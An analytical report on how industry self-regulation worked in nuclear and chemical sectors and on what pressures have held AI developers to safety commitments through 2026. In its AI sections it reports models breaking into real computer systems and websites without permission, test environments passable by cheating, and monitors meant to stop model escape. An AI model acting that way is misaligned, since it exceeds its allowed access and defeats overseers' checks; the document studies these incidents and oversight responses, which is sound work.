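INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a dinner afterwards with a larger audience, INPO named only the plants that got a 1. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) cites one executive as saying that, at INPO, chief executives do challenge one another about their decisions.

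Plants with better INPO grades also paid lower insurance premiums. Nuclear companies insure their plants through a mutual company that they own together, and its staff could look at the grades. No company had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

INPO also had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had its own inspectors at every plant and could order a shutdown. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

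The case of Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that INPO needed this support. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. They inspected again, held meetings and sent letters, but the company did not do enough. According to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a watchdog group, on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric then needed the NRC's permission to restart, and a panel convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan.

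In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent Philadelphia Electric a letter about its "serious performance problems". The company's president forwarded it to the NRC, saying that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later. Pate harshly criticized the company, calling Peach Bottom an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. But INPO had been complaining for more than two years before the shutdown, with no comparable effect. Once the plant needed the regulator's consent to earn money, the opinion of other nuclear companies mattered far more.

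### Whether INPO made plants safer

The oil spill commission reported that the nuclear industry had greatly reduced emergency shutdowns and cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level. It concluded that INPO appeared to have helped. That is probably right, but nearly every American nuclear company belonged to INPO, so there was no outside group to compare them with. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Nobody can say with much confidence how much of the improvement came from INPO, the tighter rules or the added experience.

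There were also failures. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the industry and the NRC had let known safety problems persist for years, and that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. INPO's regular inspections had not prevented the damage, and later reviews concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented it by following their own procedures. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it, a problem auditors in general share.

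INPO keeps its grades secret from the public, saying that plant staff speak more freely to inspectors if their words will not appear in a newspaper. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the things that make companies accountable to INPO, along with tough language, numerical grades and insurance rates. In 1985 a panel of industry leaders recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants. The industry rejected this proposal but accepted all the panel's other recommendations. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, made a similar proposal in 1992.

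Secrecy prevents people who live near a plant from learning that other plant owners consider it badly run. Secrecy is easier to defend when a regulator with power to close the plant hears about the worst cases. Without such a regulator, the public would have to trust chief executives meeting in private to act against a fellow executive.

### Responsible Care before outside audits

The chemical industry had a similar shock in December 1984, when a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it a few years later. Members promised to follow codes of practice on subjects such as pollution, accidents and transport. Jennifer Nash, who compared such codes across industries, notes that trade associations have imposed them only where the public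 considers an industry unsafe or untrustworthy.

The association could expel members who ignored the codes, but in the programme's first decade members mostly assessed their own progress. Some observers thought peer pressure was enough. The oil spill commission quoted an analysis which found that executives from leading companies used industry meetings to press laggards to comply.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the Responsible Care programme had reduced pollution. American factories must report their toxic releases to the government each year, and King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and judged each factory against others of similar size in the same line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was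 some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

One objection is that members may have differed from non-members to begin with. Companies with the worst pollution had the most to gain from a better image, and they may also have been the slowest to clean up for reasons unrelated to the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by using factors that influenced whether a company joined but should not have affected how much a particular plant polluted. Using data on several thousand plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling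 by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back three to four years.

That estimate assumes that the chosen factors had no other connection with pollution, which is hard to verify. But two studies with different methods found no benefit, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the early programme did not reduce toxic releases.

Without the comparison group, Responsible Care would have looked like a success, because its members' pollution was falling. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the whole industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Most of the evidence for INPO is the kind of before-and-after comparison that would have been misleading for Responsible Care.

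*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three reasons why self-regulation programmes can fail. Heavy polluters are especially likely to join because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. Once they have the label, they can ease their efforts to cut pollution. Companies can also benefit from the industry's better reputation without joining. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already found such collective action problems in Australia's version of Responsible Care.

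The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. In a companion study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced accidents at chemical plants by about two thirds. This would make sense, because an explosion stops production, injures the company's own workers and is obvious to everyone. A slow release of toxic gas mainly harms the neighbours, few of whom can tell where it came from. If both estimates are right, the same companies kept their promise to prevent accidents, which would have hurt them, but neglected their promise to reduce toxic releases.

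### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the American trade association began to replace its codes with a single management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. It later required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. Basta, writing in the trade press, found it remarkable that compliance and audits had become compulsory, especially in a programme that may have begun as a defence against regulation.

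An auditor can verify that a company has set targets, assigned responsibility for them and kept records. This makes it much harder to sign up and do nothing. But a company can have excellent procedures and still pollute heavily if it sets easy targets. The two pollution studies cannot show how much the audits helped, because their data end before the audits began.

### What INPO had that Responsible Care lacked

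INPO sent experts to inspect each plant, while Responsible Care in its early years relied largely on members' own reports. When INPO gave a plant a bad grade, every other chief executive in the industry learned of it and the plant's insurance premium rose. A very bad grade could lead to the plant's closure. A chemical company that neglected the Responsible Care codes risked uncomfortable conversations and, in theory, expulsion from a trade association.

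The nuclear industry was also easier to police than the chemical industry. It had 26 companies with similar plants at fixed sites, and few of them competed for the same customers. There were far more chemical companies, they made thousands of different products, and many were direct rivals. It is therefore hard to tell how much of INPO's apparent success came from its methods and how much from the kind of industry it oversaw.

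In the oil industry, it also seems to matter who sets the standards. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbyist, wrote many of the safety standards for offshore drilling, and the government adopted some of them as regulations. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's proposed standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already achieve. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both. INPO's only task is to promote safety and reliability, and the commission advised oil companies to set up a separate safety institute instead of giving the job to their lobbyists.

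The US Navy went further in separating safety from other goals. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years. After USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created a certification system called SUBSAFE, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a third group enforces the safety rules. SUBSAFE also requires objective evidence that each piece of critical work meets the standard, so a manager who is behind schedule cannot approve a weld because it looks good enough. This requirement guards against the gradual acceptance of defects that preceded the loss of Challenger.

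The Navy could impose this by order, but companies have to agree to let one another's experts in. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that oil companies could learn from INPO's principles, but said their industry kept moving to new places and new technologies. Michael Bromwich, the chief offshore regulator, warned that inspections might expose confidential technology to rivals. The commission thought an institute could protect such secrets and still share what it learned about safety. It also noted that before Three Mile Island, nuclear companies had been nearly as isolated from one another as oil companies were, and that they began to cooperate only after the accident frightened them.

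## Who has punished AI developers without a court, and with what effect

When American nuclear companies criticized a badly run plant, they could also have its insurance premiums raised and tell the regulator. People who think an AI developer has broken a safety commitment can usually only refuse to cooperate with it.

| Who | What they can see | What they can withhold | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
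| Staff | Tests, logs and arguments within their own teams | Their work and their silence | Pay, shares and perhaps a career in a small field |
| Researchers elsewhere | Published reports and the behaviour of released models | Joint work, endorsement, willingness to take a job | Access to models and sometimes funding |
| Watchdog groups | Published policies and changes to them | Praise | Staff time, and credibility if they are wrong |
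| Customers | Price and performance | Their business | A worse or dearer model |
| Investors | Accounts, legal filings and what executives tell them | Capital | Lower returns |
| Rival developers | Similar problems in their own work, and what recruits tell them | Shared research and information | Legal risk if they act together |

Staff see the most of a developer's safety work and also have the most to lose. Customers and investors could hurt the developer far more than staff could, but they see little of that work.

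### Scores based on what companies publish

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two team members scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled disagreements. About half the final scores were positive, so two people marking at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time.

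The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but the scores it reports for individual companies imply 8 points out of a possible 48, which is 17%.)

These scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. A zero means the scorers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores zero. Such a company may be right to publish nothing, since details of its defences could help a thief. A company can also score higher than its conduct deserves. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no audio or image models that would need it. Meta got the point for protecting children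 because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o shows how much such a score can miss. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* repeated a whistleblower's account to the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed the model's internal tests through in one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI still met all three of Wang and colleagues' red-teaming indicators, which cover whether insiders and outsiders did the testing and which risks they examined, but not how long the testing took.

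A company can raise its score just by publishing more. This still has some value, because staff and prosecutors can check specific published claims against the facts.

### What the Midas Project's complaints achieved

The Midas Project, the group that complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, keeps a public record of how developers change or break their safety policies. Gallagher describes several of its cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

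In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its policy, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the group asked about them, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied. When it asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. That is plausible but unproved, since a model can also score higher when given more time to reason. Even if Google's first answer was true, it was inadequate, because the promise depends on performance and not on which model is used.

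The xAI case required much less judgement. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have started to take its limit seriously, or the model may just have happened to fall below it.

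The complaints have had little visible effect, though Google gave a fuller answer when questioned and OpenAI admitted that its wording was ambiguous. Gallagher concludes that the companies are not following their rules "and no one is making them". xAI's limit and score were both public, so lack of proof hardly explains why no one made it comply. Nobody xAI depended on seems to have cared enough to withhold anything from it.

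### The staff letter and the training pauses

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research done by AI could advance faster than people's ability to control the results, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" it. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, later counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all staff at such companies.

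The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter's signatories did not ask for a pause. They also accused no company of breaking a promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Employees therefore risked little by signing, which makes the letter a weak protest. Its main use was probably to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, which is the reason John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave for signing. A tester who wants to question a rushed schedule is in a stronger position if colleagues all know that the chief scientist has similar worries.

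OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed training pauses within five weeks, and some people in the industry credited the letter. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked, "Pacing the frontier success story?" But much else had happened in the meantime, so the letter may not have caused the pauses.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments for about a month |
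| July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
| 28 July | CNN reports the staff letter |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three cases in which its models got into real computer systems during tests |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online |
| 7 August | OpenAI concludes that its unreleased model Astra may have "Critical" hacking ability |
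| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces that it paused some riskier training for several weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown, the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible hacking ability, and does not mention the letter. OpenAI stopped some research immediately after the attack, before the letter appeared. Reuters asked OpenAI when the two-week pause began and got no answer (*OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*), so the pause may have started before or after the letter.

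Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise attributes the company's pauses to the incidents, and mentions the letter only when discussing coordination across the industry. The company could evidently slow down part of its work without public pressure, since it had imposed a freeze in April, before the letter and any of the summer's incidents. Staff had been building training environments faster than reviewers could check them, and some training runs had exposed the models' chains of thought. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

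Companies may prefer to say that they responded to evidence rather than to their staff, so their silence about the letter proves little by itself. Their actions during the pauses are better evidence. They built stronger sandboxes, restricted internet access and added monitors that can stop a model if it tries to escape. These measures address break-ins, but the signatories had been worried about the speed of automated research, and neither company adopted a limit on that in August. OpenAI paused training again in September, after it disclosed that agents had entered government websites without permission.

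The incidents were therefore probably the main cause, and the letter may have made the pauses easier to defend. An unnamed source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had started the change in thinking (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had also added political pressure by threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot (*OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*, 2026). OpenAI's published policy seems to have had an effect too. The company told Reuters that it had restricted work on Astra in line with its Preparedness Framework, so it apparently kept a safety commitment at some expense. It estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

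### Resigning and objecting from within

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown four days later and promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point without naming him, but did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone.

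The resignation may have affected the timing, but four days is a short time to write 3,800 words and agree on a plan for outside access. Amodei gave two other reasons for changing his mind, the speed of recent progress and the Hugging Face attack. Something similar happened at OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting, after resignations, warnings from former researchers and further disclosures about escaped agents.

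Staff who stay at a company can raise concerns while there is still a decision to influence, whereas those who resign can no longer see what the company is doing or threaten to leave again. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The researchers had to persuade only a few managers who could read the same test results, rather than prove a breach to outsiders, and the company had several other reasons to be careful at the time.

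### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in early October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. All three had publicly expressed alarm about the risks of AI.

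Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him in a conversation that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprinted. He believed that OpenAI had really fired him for warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he was suspected of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

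In a statement quoted at length in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter had mentioned, but did not say what the breach was. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the letter's main requests, which were to let outside assessors into the company, keep models monitorable and allow open discussion with other safety researchers.

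Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that an employer may have good legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. He also reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. In 2024 OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

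The dismissals can deter other staff whichever account is right. Suppose an employee would lose $1 million in pay and shares if dismissed. If she thinks a frank talk with an outside evaluator carries a 0.1% risk of dismissal, the expected cost is $1,000, which she may well accept. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 2%, the expected cost rises to $20,000. A clear rule would let her avoid the forbidden subjects and speak freely about the rest. Without one, she has to avoid anything that might count as sensitive, which probably includes much of what an evaluator needs to know.

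The researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A developer can do this in advance, as Anthropic did when it signed an agreement with METR that lets Anthropic employees share confidential information about the company's own incidents.

### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger or a violation. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. Because reasonable cause is enough, the law can protect an employee who reports a breach that could not be proved in court.

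The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not list journalists or private evaluators such as METR. This part of the Act would therefore probably not help Korbak if he lost his job for what he told METR, but it might if he lost it for warning his managers about a sufficiently serious danger. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, so OpenAI would then have to give a court the explanation it has withheld from the public.

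SB 53 makes a large developer's promises binding only if they are in its published framework, so the developer can partly decide which breaches the law covers. Gallagher reports that shortly before the Act took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to satisfy it and left its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also written to satisfy Californian and European law, and "in some cases" it covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. An employee who reports a breach of a promise found only in a voluntary document has to argue that the breach is dangerous or that the company misled the public.

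Three other whistleblower laws also don't protect someone merely for saying that a company broke its word. An older Californian statute protects employees in any industry who tell the government or a superior about what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower rules to people who report infringements of that Act. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its staff may now have some protection if they report that a safety claim misled investors.

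### Whether customers and investors punished Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training. This is a fair test of whether the market punishes a company for breaking or abandoning a commitment, because the change was public and the promise had distinguished Anthropic from other developers.

Anthropic's sales show no sign that customers punished it for the revision. Gallagher put its annualised revenue at nearly $20 billion in the weeks afterwards. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese business report, put it above $65 billion by the end of July. Any loss from customers leaving in protest was far too small to notice, though nobody knows how fast sales would have grown without the revision.

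Investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion on its first day of trading and at about $1.3 trillion soon afterwards, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Technology shares were falling generally, so neither figure is strong evidence of how a policy change nine months earlier affected the company's value. No public data seem to isolate an effect on hiring or departures either. Coxon moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he thought it more cautious than OpenAI, which suggests that a reputation for caution still attracted staff. He then left, citing the race towards self-improving AI rather than the revised policy.

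Commercial pressure can also work against safety commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that they had them could have meant a ruinous delay. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

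Investors do not always punish caution, though. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches. But a major stock index was adding Anthropic the same day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The post also points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. It accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company's stock market filing had disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

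### Why rivals seldom punish one another

Rival developers know better than most outsiders how long a proper test takes and where people are tempted to cut it short. But people have reason to doubt a rival's accusations, and rivals who agree to shut a developer out could break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that even common safety standards and limits on speed would be legally difficult, and wants the US government to grant an exemption.

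Rivals have had more influence by example. Anthropic searched its own tests for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one, and found the three cases it reported in July. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards, and that OpenAI announced a pause four days later. By the end of the month Anthropic had disclosed pauses of its own. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers leave. Such competition rewards announcements, which are easy to see. Liu quotes a sceptic who wondered whether a "safety pause" might become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly.

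### Which pressures changed conduct

Developers made their clearest changes in 2026 after break-ins, when they spent money, rebuilt systems and delayed training. They could not dismiss these events as differences of interpretation, because Hugging Face had its own records of what OpenAI's agents had done and the UK AI Security Institute had watched Mythos 5 misbehave in the institute's own tests. Researchers inside OpenAI also seem to have helped stop a release, though the company was already under investigation when they raised their concerns.

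Developers mostly responded to public scores, watchdog complaints and resignations with statements, and it is hard to name a model that one withdrew because of them. The staff letter probably had a similar effect, although it may have strengthened people arguing privately for caution. Customers do not appear to have punished Anthropic for abandoning its best-known promise.

Three people who had worked on oversight received the harshest personal penalty. No manager seems to have received a comparable penalty for breaking a safety commitment.

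## How assessors inside a company change what can be known

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with almost as much access as an employee. The assessor can examine a developer's confidential evidence and publish a judgement about it. Readers who trust the assessor can then react to a breach without seeing the evidence, and no employee has to leak it.

### Learning from evidence that stays secret

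Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a company has broken a promise about training. An assessor then goes through the company's records. If there was a breach, the assessor finds and reports it 60% of the time, and if there wasn't, the assessor reports one by mistake 3% of the time. A report of a breach is therefore 20 times as likely when there was one as when there wasn't, so it raises the probability of a breach from 10% to 69%. If the assessor reports no breach, the probability falls to about 4%.

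Now suppose the company can veto publication and blocks three quarters of bad reports, and outsiders cannot tell a blocked report from an assessment that found nothing. If no bad report appears, the probability of a breach falls only to about 9%. A veto therefore harms a company that keeps its promises, because the assessment provides weaker evidence that it has kept them.

An assessor's report lets many more people recognise a breach, but it is seldom enough to make the breach provable. A court would want the logs themselves and the chance to question whoever kept them, and an assessor who has promised confidentiality cannot simply hand over the logs. The report is more useful for helping a prosecutor decide what to request. A company can more easily respond with blog posts to a subpoena for everything about safety than to one for records of a specific training run in a specific week.

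Preparing records for an outside assessor can also show a company what it has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found a fourth break-in by its models after it had disclosed three. Its first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

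### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see their work.

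METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026) quotes a further term that lets METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This discourages excessive redaction, because readers who learn that METR objected to a cut will suspect the worst about what was there.

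Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Like METR, evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, but they receive less information. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, but on much narrower terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* both quote the announcement at length.

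| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months, with access to approved staff only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed, and the scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results about models that only OpenAI uses |
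| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The assessors publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI agreed not to make Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can remove the evidence for a finding. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that OpenAI may also withhold data from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

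The rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings. But much of the evidence of a contextual breach is what people say about their work, such as a tester's remark that nobody expected the shortened tests to find anything. If OpenAI won't confirm the remark and no document records it, Apollo can't publish it. The rule therefore brings back some of the difficulty in proving breaches that an embedded assessor is supposed to avoid.

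Employees may also hesitate to make such remarks. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to volunteer on those terms after the dismissal of three researchers over outside communications. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

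Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap matters more for safety commitments than any limit on access. The assessments mostly cover how the models behave and how well OpenAI can detect misbehaviour, so OpenAI could pass all four in a year when it broke its Preparedness Framework. METR's remit at Anthropic does include the company's practices.

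Reuters cited two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express). Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. The companies reasonably feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. An assessor that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

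### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's documents for a year before its staff began working inside the company. Its review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appeared on 20 October but was done under an earlier, much weaker arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed only minor points after hearing the company's comments.

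Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that risk is low. It claims, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across many situations without the company knowing, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. METR's best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

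Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. So METR's agreement could soon be out of date. If the models are safe mostly because they are not yet capable enough to do great damage, each more capable model weakens the case that they are safe, even if the company's safeguards stay as good as they were.

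The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of METR's review still don't know what the examples were, but they know that the examples lowered a competent outsider's opinion of the monitoring. Without METR, those readers would probably have taken the public version at face value, and a court with only that version could not have found anything false in it.

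METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, relied on much more evidence, including extensive data that Anthropic had not made public. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

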